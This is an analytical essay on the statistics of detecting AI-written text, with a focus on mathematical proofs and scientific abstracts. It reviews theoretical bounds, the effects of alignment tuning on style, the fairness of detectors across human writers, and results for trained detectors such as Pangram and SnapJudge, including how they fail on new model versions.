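The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues holds for any two distributions. To conclude that detection gets harder as models improve, they had to assume that more advanced models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. They call this assumption intuitive but concede that it is very hard to test, because nobody can measure the true TV from a limited sample of texts.

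The paper reports two experiments in support. In one, small neural networks learned to reproduce artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks came closer to the original. In the other, the researchers compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The larger versions came closer to web text at every sequence length tested. But a comparison this coarse could miss a preference for "hence" over "so", since both words might belong to the same group. GPT-2 also had no alignment tuning.

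*Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) makes a bolder version of the argument. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to human text, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance (TV) by √(KL/2), so TV goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Ganie concludes that detection becomes impossible in the limit.

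The inequality is sound, but AI text is still far from the point where detection fails, because KL divergence adds up over a text. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less, the KL divergence of the whole text must be at most 0.02. In a 10,000-token paper, that is an average of 0.000002 per token. A model could predict human prose almost perfectly at each step and still produce a detectable difference over a whole paper.

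A more serious problem is that the models people use have also been tuned for alignment, which has a different goal. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the answers people prefer to receive and the answers they would give themselves. Training on preferences multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with how much people like it. If a model starts out writing exactly like people, any such preference moves it away from them. In the synonym example, suppose raters find "hence" slightly more elegant, and training gives it a weight of 7 against 3 for "so". A model that began by choosing "hence" 50% of the time would end up choosing it 70% of the time, and the raters would be right to think its prose had improved.

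Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, using only answers written by people. Giving extra weight to the popular answers made the models worse at predicting new human answers than training on all the answers equally. So did giving extra weight to the unpopular ones, or assigning the same weights at random. Any uneven weighting distorts the distribution, whichever answers it favors. Training directly on human answers, without preferences, was the most reliable way to make a model more human-like. A developer could therefore reduce the gap, but only by training the model to match human answers rather than to produce answers people like.

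Comparisons of style also suggest that models without alignment tuning write more like people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that an untuned version of Llama 3.1 was the closest to human English overall. Davinci-002, the oldest untuned model in the comparison, also did very well. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which found that tuned models used some grammatically correct constructions more often than people did. They used present participial clauses ("…, showing that the sequence converges") two to five times as often, and nominalisations, such as "the convergence of" for "converges", 1.5 to 2 times as often.

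A single habit of this kind can be enough to identify a long text. If people used a participial clause in 10% of their sentences and a model in 20%, the formula gives about 184 sentences for 95% detection at 1% false positives, which is less than most papers contain. (The two percentages are invented, and sentences in one paper are not fully independent.)

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) counted 67 grammatical features in roughly the first 400 tokens of introductions to computational linguistics papers and of introductions that seven open models wrote from the papers' abstracts. Because any two samples differ a little by chance, they also measured the distance between random samples of the human introductions. The models' introductions were further from the human ones than the human samples were from each other, and the same was true in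 the four other genres they tested. Larger models were not consistently closer to human writing. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the leading models of late 2026, but it doesn't support the idea that scale alone makes models' writing more human-like.

AI and human text will probably still converge somewhat, because made-up nonsense is easy to tell from a mathematician's writing, and removing it reduces the total variation (TV) distance between the two. Once the text is correct, though, further gains in quality may move it towards human writing, away from it, or neither. The mathematics implies that detection needs more text if the distance shrinks, but it doesn't establish that the distance will shrink.

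### Which people the AI text has to match

The argument so far treats human writing as one distribution. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues criticise Sadasivan and colleagues for this assumption in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). Schnell goes further and argues that no standard distribution of human prose exists, because a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist revising a paragraph do not draw from the same one. AI text has no single distribution either, since it changes with the model, the prompt and any later editing. When each side is a family of distributions, statisticians look for the "least favourable" pair, which here means the human and AI distributions that are hardest to tell apart.

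The synonym example changes if writers have different habits. An average of 50% for "hence" could mean that every mathematician alternates, or that half of them always write "hence" and the other half never do. In the second case, a detector that counted "hence" would flag half of them every time. The example works only if the choices involve many different words and a person's habits with one word barely help predict their habits with the others.

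Variety among human writers can make a model that copies one of them easier to detect, but it also concentrates the false positives on that writer. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians publish equally often, each in an unmistakable style, and a model copies one of them perfectly. No detector could tell the model's papers from that mathematician's, but the total variation distance (TV) between the model's papers and the whole group's is 0.999. A detector that flags the copied style would catch every AI paper and wrongly flag only 0.1% of human papers on average, all of them by the mathematician the model copied.

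Chakraborty and colleagues say that models are unlikely ever to match the writing of people as a group exactly, because people are so diverse. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers individual students instead. An examiner usually does not know how a particular student writes, so a fair detector must keep its false-positive rate under a low limit for every student, not just on average. Its detection rate then cannot exceed that limit plus the TV between the model and the student whose writing is closest to it. If that TV is 0.05 and the limit is 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI submissions.

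Garland also gives a version for averages. Suppose 10% of students write within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of the model, and a detector catches 80% of AI work. The detector must then flag at least 75% of the work those students write themselves. That is 7.5% of all human work, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one paper. Neither improving the detector nor holding the AI model at its present level can change this.

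This depends on whether such students exist, and Garland stresses that the numbers are illustrations. The main evidence is a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Schnell compares it with a study in which detectors built for graduate admission essays separated human from ChatGPT text almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. The early detectors may simply have been bad. Still, many human writers would plausibly come close to a model when writing something short and conventional, such as a routine lemma. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Zamaraeva et al., 2026) describes a study of news articles in which human writers differed more from one another than from any of the models, so a model that writes like an average person would still write much like some real people.

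A detector's false positive rate can differ widely even between two ordinary kinds of human text. Janga and Zhan used a mixture of human sources to set a threshold for 50-token passages, aiming for 5% false positives. The actual rate was 13.2% on encyclopedia text and 0.8% on news.

A claim that AI text matches "competent human writing" is incomplete without specifying which writers are meant. For proofs, the comparison might be with text that research mathematicians wrote in English for journals between 2015 and 2020, before copy-editing. AI text that matches theirs might not match the writing of doctoral students, textbook authors or mathematicians working in a second language. The date also matters, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

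### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

With a population and a length fixed, "indistinguishable" can still mean four things, and each calls for a different test.

Text is *indistinguishable to readers* if competent human readers do no better than chance at telling it from human text. To test this, show such readers an equal mixture of unlabelled human and AI texts, matched for topic and length. When accuracy is near 50%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 385 judgements. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,600. These figures assume that the judgements are independent. If five readers each judge the same 77 texts, their 385 judgements carry less information, because one unusual text or one reader's mistaken idea of how AI writes can affect many of them. A result of 50% does not prove that the total variation distance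 (TV) is zero. With 385 judgements, it is compatible with a true accuracy of 55%, which requires a TV of at least 0.1.

A model's text is *indistinguishable to existing detectors* if detectors built before the model's release do no better than chance on it. A tester fixes the detectors and their thresholds in advance, using human text from the named population, and then runs them on the new model's output. At chance, a detector that flags 1% of human papers also flags about 1% of AI papers. A new model could pass this test simply because the detectors were built without examples of its text.

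Text that is *indistinguishable to retrained detectors* passes a harder test, in which the tester trains new detectors on labelled examples of the model's output and tests them on fresh texts. The training and test sets should not share papers, authors or prompts, or the detector may learn to recognise topics instead of differences between AI and human text. This test can refute a claim of indistinguishability much more easily than it can support one. As Garland explains, an accuracy of *a* on an equal mixture shows that the TV is at least 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 60% proves a TV of 0.2 or more. But an accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the TV is zero, because a better detector might have succeeded. Repeated failure by strong detectors with plenty of training data would still be good evidence that few detectable differences remain.

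Finally, text is *indistinguishable in principle* if the human and AI distributions are identical, so the TV is zero and no detector can beat chance, however long the text. No experiment can establish this, because a difference could be too small to detect. For example, if a model took its favourite option 50.1% of the time instead of 50%, a detector would need about four million independent choices to find the difference reliably. However, a single detector that consistently beats chance would disprove indistinguishability. A provider could also deliberately make its text distinguishable by adding a watermark, which raises the TV for whoever holds the key.

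Only the last of these guarantees the other three. Text can fool readers and still be easy for a trained detector to identify. A reader who knows the field might also notice something a detector misses, such as a lemma that no specialist would bother to prove.

Average accuracy can be misleading in all of these tests. The model described earlier writes proofs identical to people's except for a phrase in one proof out of ten. The best possible accuracy on an equal mixture is 55% and the AUROC is 0.55, so readers could easily appear to do no better than chance in a test with a margin of 5 points. Yet anyone who knows the phrase can identify a tenth of the AI proofs with certainty. If a model writes "hence" 60% of the time where people write it 50% of the time, the best possible accuracy from a single word is also 55%, but each "hence" only multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 1.2. To tell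 these cases apart, a tester can ask readers how sure they are and check their most confident verdicts separately. Among 385 proofs, half by the first model, about 19 would contain the phrase.

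## What trained detectors find in correct proofs and papers

A trained detector can put a lower bound on how much AI and human proofs differ, which the mathematics of detection alone leaves open. If it catches 90% of AI proofs and flags 1% of human ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.89, even if nobody can describe the difference. Trained detectors are therefore the best available test of step 3, the claim that correct, fluent text contains no evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote it.

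### How developers build a trained detector

To train a detector, developers start with text that people certainly wrote, which in practice means text from before ChatGPT. A language model then writes a counterpart to each human passage on the same subject. Emi and Spero (2024) call these "synthetic mirrors" in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. Without the pairing, a detector might learn to recognise topics instead of AI writing. If all the human passages were about algebraic geometry and all the AI ones about cookery, it could score perfectly on them and be useless on anything else.

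The developers then fine-tune a language model on the pairs, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. They replace its usual output, a probability for every possible next token, with a probability for each label. They don't specify which features the model should use. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes count the most.

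Finally, the developers set the threshold, using human passages that the detector has not seen.

Emi and Spero added a step called hard negative mining. They ran the detector over a large pool of human text, collected the passages it wrongly flagged as AI, had a model write a mirror for each, and trained the detector again on both. These passages are the human writing that looks most like AI text, so the extra pairs train the detector to make finer distinctions.

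Pangram 4, the commercial version of July 2026, uses the same kind of pairs. Its developers also have models edit parts of the human originals so that the detector learns to recognise mixed text (Ronacher, 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*). The company reports a detection rate of 99.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or one human document in 24,000 (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake …*).

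Those figures may not apply to mathematics. Huang and colleagues point out that Pangram's own evaluation left out mathematical prompts. The documentation of an earlier version, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), reports false-positive rates of 0.02% on academic writing and 0.01% on biomedical papers. It also warns that dense equations are more likely to cause false positives and that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors.

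In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) makes the fair complaint that the company publishes articles that report only missed AI texts or only false positives. Bender is also suspicious of one perfect result, no false positives in 25,996 student essays, because perfect scores often mean that test data has leaked into the training data. This result is weak evidence of a leak, because at the company's claimed false positive rate, Pangram 4 would flag about one of these essays on average, and none about a third of the time.

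### Why measures of predictability fail on mathematics

Older detectors look for text that a language model finds easy to predict. *GLTR* (2019) used a small version of GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each token given the ones before it, then coloured each token by its rank among the model's predictions. In one sample written by a larger version of GPT-2, none of the tokens fell in the least expected group. Human writers choose unexpected words more often. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, but Pangram does not.

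Binoculars, the predictability test mentioned earlier, detected 77% of the AI texts in a general benchmark covering six chat models, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Huang and colleagues ran it on mathematical proofs in LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which most mathematicians write their papers. It detected 9% of the proofs by open models and 0.6% of those by leading commercial ones. Detection therefore seems to depend on both the subject and the model.

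Huang and colleagues did not test why the method fails, but there are two likely reasons. Human technical prose is predictable, so a threshold that wrongly flags only 1 human passage in 1,000 has to be so strict that few AI passages meet it. The scoring model is also given the passage without the rest of the paper. If the paper defines an unusual symbol on page 2, the model will give that symbol a low probability in a proof on page 9, whoever wrote the proof.

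### Rewriting one passage of a human paper

In Huang and colleagues' main test, models rewrote single passages of human papers that were posted to arXiv between 2019 and 2021 and never revised. The models were instructed to write to an approximate length and to follow the paper's style, notation and phrasing as closely as they could. This makes detection harder than when a model writes in its default style.

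Ten open models and five commercial ones wrote the replacements. The commercial models, which Huang and colleagues call frontier models, were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This produced about 47,000 pairs of proofs and 45,000 pairs of paragraphs. A model might have memorised the original paper, so the researchers discarded the 0.3% of AI passages that shared too many eight-word sequences with the human version. They also used different papers for training and testing.

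They then fine-tuned three detectors, all based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B. One takes the LaTeX source as input, one takes text extracted from the PDF, and the third, SnapJudge, takes an image of the printed passage. The source contains the most information. For example, it shows whether the author marked a formula with dollar signs or with backslashes and brackets, a difference that disappears in print. Extracted text contains the least, because extraction scrambles fractions, subscripts and the layout of equations. SnapJudge needs only a screenshot, which readers can always take, whereas they rarely have the source.

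The table gives detection rates for the five frontier models. The false-positive rate is 0.1% in every row except the one for Pangram's own labels, which the company makes much stricter.

| Detector | Input | Proofs | Ordinary paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Extracted text | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | Extracted text | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32.4% | 69.4% |
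| Pangram 4, recalibrated | Extracted text | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Pangram 4, recalibrated | LaTeX | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' text detector | Extracted text | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| SnapJudge | Page image | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' LaTeX detector | LaTeX | 93.8% | 95.7% |

The rates for SnapJudge imply a total variation distance of at least 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, between the human and AI passages. Step 3 is therefore false by a wide margin for these models and this human population.

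On its website, *AI Detector*, Pangram reports 99.9% accuracy on text by Claude Sonnet 5, but Pangram 4's labels caught only 35% of that model's proofs in the extracted text. Recalibration roughly doubled the detection rate for all five models together, so Pangram 4 was already giving many AI proofs higher scores than human ones, but its standard threshold was too strict to flag them. Even at a similarly strict false-positive rate of 0.005%, Huang and colleagues' own text detector caught 75% of the proofs, so training on mathematics clearly helps.

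At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, SnapJudge still detected 67% of AI-written proofs and 80% of AI-written paragraphs. These figures are somewhat uncertain because only three or four of the roughly 350,000 human passages determine the threshold at that rate, compared with about 350 at a rate of 0.1%.

All three detectors also caught more than 80% of the AI proofs in passages of fewer than 100 words, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose such a proof contained only ten free choices with two options each, and people picked either option equally often. To keep false positives at 0.1%, a detector could flag a proof only if all ten choices matched the model's usual option, which happens by chance in one human proof in 1,024. Catching 80% of the AI proofs would then require the model to pick its usual option 98% of the time. More likely, a short proof contains many more than ten choices, some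 of them in the formulas.

### Formulas, errors and wording

Step 3 could still hold if the detectors react only to the English around the mathematics, since they would then miss a proof made up mostly of formulas. It could also hold if they react to mistakes, which better models will stop making.

To test the first, Huang and colleagues grouped passages by the share of their LaTeX characters that lay inside formulas. Detection fell as this share rose but stayed above 75%. They also ran the LaTeX detector on passages with the formulas deleted or replaced by placeholders. Its detection rate dropped sharply, which suggests that formulas contain evidence of who wrote them. However, part of the drop may have occurred because the detector hadn't been trained on text altered in this way. The researchers did retrain the simple classifiers on stripped text, and these lost only one or two points without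 the formulas and failed almost completely on the formulas alone. So formulas do seem to contain evidence of authorship, but it is too subtle to detect by counting symbols.

The test described at the start contradicts the second explanation, because the detectors caught correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones and flagged no incorrect human proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge in that test, read 1,100 pairs of proofs and also rated how similar the two proofs in each pair were in mathematical content. AI proofs that made essentially the same argument as the human proof were almost as easy to detect as those that made a different one.

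However, GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, makes mistakes. In a separate check with a different prompt, it scored 17 proofs from withdrawn conference papers in which reviewers had found a flaw, and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. It found a serious problem in 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and 2 of the other 13. So some of the AI proofs in the "correct" group probably contain errors. But if the detectors worked only by recognising errors, they could identify an AI proof in that group only when the judge had missed an error in it. To account for the detectors' results, the judge would have to be wrong about most of the proofs it passed, a much higher error rate than in the check.

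Another experiment separates wording from content more directly. An open model outlined the logical steps of a human-written proof in its own words, then wrote a new proof from that outline, so the argument was the human author's but all the wording was the model's. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, SnapJudge detected 94% of these proofs. It detected 8% when a model reworded the whole proof at once with access to the original, and 0.7% when the model reworded it one sentence at a time. The traces SnapJudge detects seem to come mainly from composing a passage from scratch, including how the model orders, joins and spells out the steps, and much less from the choice of words within a sentence.

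Qwen3.5 was probably trained on many of the original papers before the researchers fine-tuned it, so detectors built on it might flag any text that was not in its training data. The rewording results suggest otherwise, because a reworded proof is also new text and SnapJudge rarely flagged those. Papers from August 2026 provide another test, since they appeared after Qwen3.5 did. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would flag nearly all of their proofs, but the LaTeX detector flagged only 17.6% of those in mathematics papers. At the same threshold, it catches about 85% of proofs by the frontier models.

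### Results on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out while Huang and colleagues were preparing their paper. The researchers had each model write 100 proofs and 100 paragraphs, and ran the existing detectors on them at a false-positive rate of 0.005%. They then added 269 other passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, and retrained the detectors.

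| Test passages | SnapJudge before | SnapJudge after | LaTeX detector before | LaTeX detector after | Pangram 4 on LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 19.9% | 75.3% | 39.5% | 78.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, paragraphs | 22.1% | 64.2% | 46.5% | 53.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, proofs | 42.7% | 59.4% | 42.9% | 68.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, paragraphs | 27.1% | 60.4% | 41.5% | 42.0% | 25.0% |

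The figures for Pangram 4 include both its "AI" and "mixed" labels. It labeled about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs "AI" and none of Claude Opus 5.5's. It did about as badly on extracted text.

These are large drops, since SnapJudge had caught 78% of the five earlier models' proofs and 86% of their paragraphs at the same threshold. But detection recovered after so little retraining that many of the new models' proofs still differ from human ones in ways the old detectors had not learned. With 100 passages per group, each rate could be off by up to ten points.

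The retrained LaTeX detector did worse on paragraphs than the image detector SnapJudge, catching 42% of Claude Opus 5.5's paragraphs where SnapJudge caught 60%. The printed page is produced from the LaTeX source, so the source contains everything in the page that could reveal its author. The best possible LaTeX detector must therefore be at least as good as the best possible image detector, which means the retrained detector missed evidence that was in the source. All of these rates are minimums for what a detector could catch, and more training data would probably raise them.

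In most cases, the retrained detectors still fell short of their earlier rates. This could be because the traces shrink with each generation of models, as the weaker version of step 3 claims, or because there were too few examples. Detection rates did not decline steadily across the earlier models. SnapJudge caught 96% of the proofs by GPT-4.1, 96% of those by the later GPT-5.1, and 82% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

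### Polished text and the count of AI proofs on arXiv

The detectors have more trouble with AI-polished text, which a person drafts and a model rewords. Huang and colleagues tested them on peer reviews, including some polished this way. At a false-positive rate of 0.005% on fully human text, the detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of the polished reviews as AI. Many conferences allow such polishing, so under their rules these flags would be false accusations.

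Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer polished reviews, but a very strict threshold also makes it miss most AI-written ones. When Huang and colleagues raised SnapJudge's threshold until it flagged at most 10% of the polished reviews, it caught 88% of the AI-written reviews in the harder part of the collection, which were written by newer models. When they allowed it to flag at most 1%, it caught 12%.

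They had trained these detectors on only two labels, human and AI, so they built new ones with a third label for polished text. On the same collection, the new detectors still correctly labelled at least 96% of the AI-written reviews, and they labelled no more than about 2% of the polished ones as fully AI-written. The detectors labelled many polished reviews as human, a milder error.

The new detectors labelled at most 1.1% of the text in any month of recent arXiv papers as polished, but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues conclude that people now use models for more than polishing. That is plausible, but real polishing may also differ from the researchers' version, in which a model reworded each passage once in response to a short instruction. If an author rewords a passage with a model five times, the detectors might label it AI-generated. Most lightly polished text probably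 passes as human, which would explain how Holzwarth and colleagues, using estimates based on vocabulary, can find AI assistance in the great majority of biomedical papers.

The same uncertainty affects the estimate that 17.6% of arXiv mathematics proofs were AI-generated in August 2026. It comes from the two-label LaTeX detector, which checked one proof from each of 3,119 mathematics papers at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The share was 39.8% in computer science papers and 37.5% in the remaining subjects. False positives can hardly explain these numbers if people still write as they used to, since the detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Nobody can check the false-positive rate for 2026, because that would require text from that year that is certain to be human.

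Missed proofs could matter more. If the AI proofs came from models that the detector catches 85% of the time, the true share in mathematics would be about 21%. If they all came from models as hard to catch as GPT-6 Astra was before retraining, it would be well over 40%. Misses may already be rising in computer science, where the flagged share of ordinary paragraphs fell from 47.6% in May to 40.8% in August. That drop is too large to be sampling error. Authors may have moved to newer models that the detector misses more often, although the mix of papers also changes over the year.

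### Why habits of style outlast errors

Developers work hard to remove errors, but they have little reason to change a habit of style in a correct proof. Post-training, which includes the alignment tuning discussed earlier, rewards a model for good answers. In its idealised form, it reweights each answer's probability according to its reward, as in the earlier example of raters who liked "hence".

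If the reward depends only on whether a proof is correct, every correct proof gets the same weight, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct proofs doesn't change. A model that wrote a correct proof with "hence" 70% of the time and with "so" 30% of the time will keep those proportions, even if training eliminates all its wrong proofs. In practice, training uses a limited number of sample answers, so a wording can also become more common because it happened to appear in more of the rewarded ones.

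Other parts of post-training can create such habits in the first place. Preference training does so whenever raters favour one correct wording over another, as in that example. Developers also train assistants on example answers, and if a small group of writers or an earlier model wrote them, the new model will tend to pick up their habits.

These habits can be as harmless as using the word "notably". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" 6 times as often. An editor might have no reason to cut any one of these words, and none of the study's 14 measures of style registered them. Similarly, Huang and colleagues tested a classifier based on features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and it caught none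 of the frontier models' proofs. The habits that identify a proof as AI-written are apparently more specific than these features, and we cannot get a list of them from a trained detector.

Models from different companies seem to share many of these habits. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller version of SnapJudge without any text by Claude Sonnet 5, the only Anthropic model in their collection. It still caught 86% of that model's proofs, compared with 93% when the training data included the model's text. When they left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only Google model, the detector caught 67% of its proofs instead of 78%. The overlap could come from similar post-training methods or from training data that contains other models' output.

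The evidence that post-training is the main cause is still indirect. Yang and colleagues found that it sharply narrows a model's choice of words, and style comparisons have found that untuned models write more like humans. But Huang and colleagues did not compare any model with its untuned version. A direct test would be to have a model complete the same proofs before and after post-training, keep the correct ones, and train a separate detector on each set. If detection rates were much higher for the post-trained version, post-training would explain most of the difference.

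## What a new model does to existing detectors

Huang and colleagues found that detection dropped on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though a little retraining reversed much of the drop. The new models may write more like people, or they may only write differently from the older models that the detectors were trained on. If better writing is the cause, detection should get worse fairly steadily from one version to the next. Testing this requires many successive models working on the same texts.

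### Twenty-three rewrites of the same abstracts

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. The versions range from OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 to Meta's Muse-Glimmer of August 2026. OpenAI made 14 of them, Alibaba five and Meta four, so the test did not include Claude or Gemini. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded the points into a new abstract, which reported the human authors' findings in almost entirely the model's wording.

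The detectors were small language models, fine-tuned on the human abstracts of 3,164 papers and one rewrite of each. Nakajima and Mizuno set every threshold to flag 1% of a separate group of human abstracts and measured detection on 791 papers that were not in the training data.

Detectors trained on the version they were judging had a median detection rate of 99.9% across the 23 versions, and 99.3% when the training data also included the same company's earlier versions. But a detector often has to be used on a new model's text before anyone has collected examples of it. To imitate this, the researchers trained detectors only on the company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study, these detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. They caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The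 rate was 99.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model just before Muse-Glimmer.

For each company, the researchers also trained a detector on the oldest version and never updated it. The one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. The one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

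So detection survived most updates and collapsed at two of them, rather than declining gradually. In an early test, *M4* (2023) found the same kind of stability within one model. A detector trained on ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 still worked on those from September.

### Why detection carries over to some versions and not others

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested each detector, trained on one model version, on rewrites by every other version. Detection depended more on a model's generation than on the company that made it. A detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4.

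Detectors trained on newer models also missed text from older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models, the newest from OpenAI in the study, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's in 41. This is hard to explain if newer text is simply closer to human writing, because a detector that could find the faint traces in GPT-5.6's text should then have easily found the more obvious ones in GPT-4's.

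Vocabulary explains much of the pattern. For each pair of versions, the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how differently the two use words. Mix the two versions' rewrites in equal parts and draw one word at random. The JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that this word gives about which version wrote it. It is 0 if both use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. In symbols, if *P* and *Q* are the two sets of word frequencies and *M* is their average,

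JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. If one version chose "hence" over "so" 50% of the time and another 70% of the time, the JSD for that choice would be about 0.03.

Across all 253 pairs, the rank correlation between the JSD and the detection rate averaged over both directions was −0.85. A value of −1 would mean that pairs whose vocabularies differed more always had lower detection rates. The correlation was still −0.79 after allowing for the time between the two releases. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that the detectors missed, also had the vocabularies furthest from those of their closest predecessors.

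The divergence may not be the cause, since a version with new vocabulary probably differs in other ways too. But a detector that used only which words occurred in each sentence collapsed at the same two points. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the JSD as an early warning that a detector needs checking. This seems to be of limited use, because anyone with a sample of a new model's text could run the old detector on it and measure the detection rate directly.

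### Unfamiliar text and indistinguishable text

A detector can fail on a text that is easy to tell from human writing. Suppose people use "crucial" in 10% of abstracts and an old model uses it in 60%. A detector trained on the old model will flag "crucial". If a new model uses the word in 1% of its abstracts, the detector will flag that model less often than it flags people. The low rate also distinguishes the new model from people, but the detector treats the word's absence as a sign of a human author.

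In the formal model in *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026), many rules may perfectly separate human text from the text of known models. Only some of those rules also separate human text from a new model's text, and nothing in the training data favours them over the others. Training the detector on the new model's text can fix this unless that text has the same distribution as human text.

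The detector trained on GPT-4 seems to miss GPT-5.4's abstracts because they differ from the text it was trained on, not because they match human ones. If they did match, it would flag about 1% of them, its false-positive rate on human abstracts. It flagged 0.2%, which is evidence that the two kinds of text differ.

Retraining is the more general test. The table gives detection rates for the two difficult versions, before and after retraining the detectors on examples of them. The last three rows come from a smaller experiment with about 500 abstracts, in which Nakajima and Mizuno also tried two simpler prompts.

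| Prompt | GPT-5, trained on earlier versions | GPT-5, trained on GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer, trained on earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer, trained on Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condense and expand, full experiment | 26.6% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Condense and expand, 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 99.0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Rewrite in academic language | 5.8% | 93.7% | 15.3% | 77.1% |
| Improve clarity and coherence | 7.9% | 95.1% | 7.1% | 75.3% |

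Retrained detectors identified 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites with a false-positive rate of about 1%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.96 between the rewrites and human abstracts. Retrained detectors could therefore reliably distinguish the two, even though detectors built before Muse-Glimmer almost completely failed to.

Detectors did worse in the smaller experiment, where models received the original abstract and a request to improve its clarity and coherence. Even for detectors trained on the matching version and prompt, the median detection rate across all 23 versions was 75.9%, compared with 97.3% under the condense-and-expand prompt with the same number of papers. The difference probably reflects how much of the text the models changed rather than how well they write, since a model that edits an existing text leaves more of the human wording in place.

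### How Pangram coped with new models

Commercial detectors have far more training data than these experimental ones, but they can also struggle with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. One day later, Masrour (2026) reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that Pangram had labelled 1,135 of 1,141 samples as fully AI-generated without having trained on the model. Ren and colleagues, however, found that Pangram labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models.

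Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts or an unfamiliar prompt could explain the gap. The subject matter probably also contributed. Masrour's published prompts include requests for application essays, a crochet pattern and a story about a snowy owl, all of which leave a model more free choices than an abstract does.

The company's later announcement supports the less flattering result. In *Meet Pangram 3.3!*, Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold on Claude Opus 4.7. If those figures refer to detection rates, the previous version had detected less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's text in the company's own tests. Ren and colleagues confirm that detection of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 rose considerably after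 the update.

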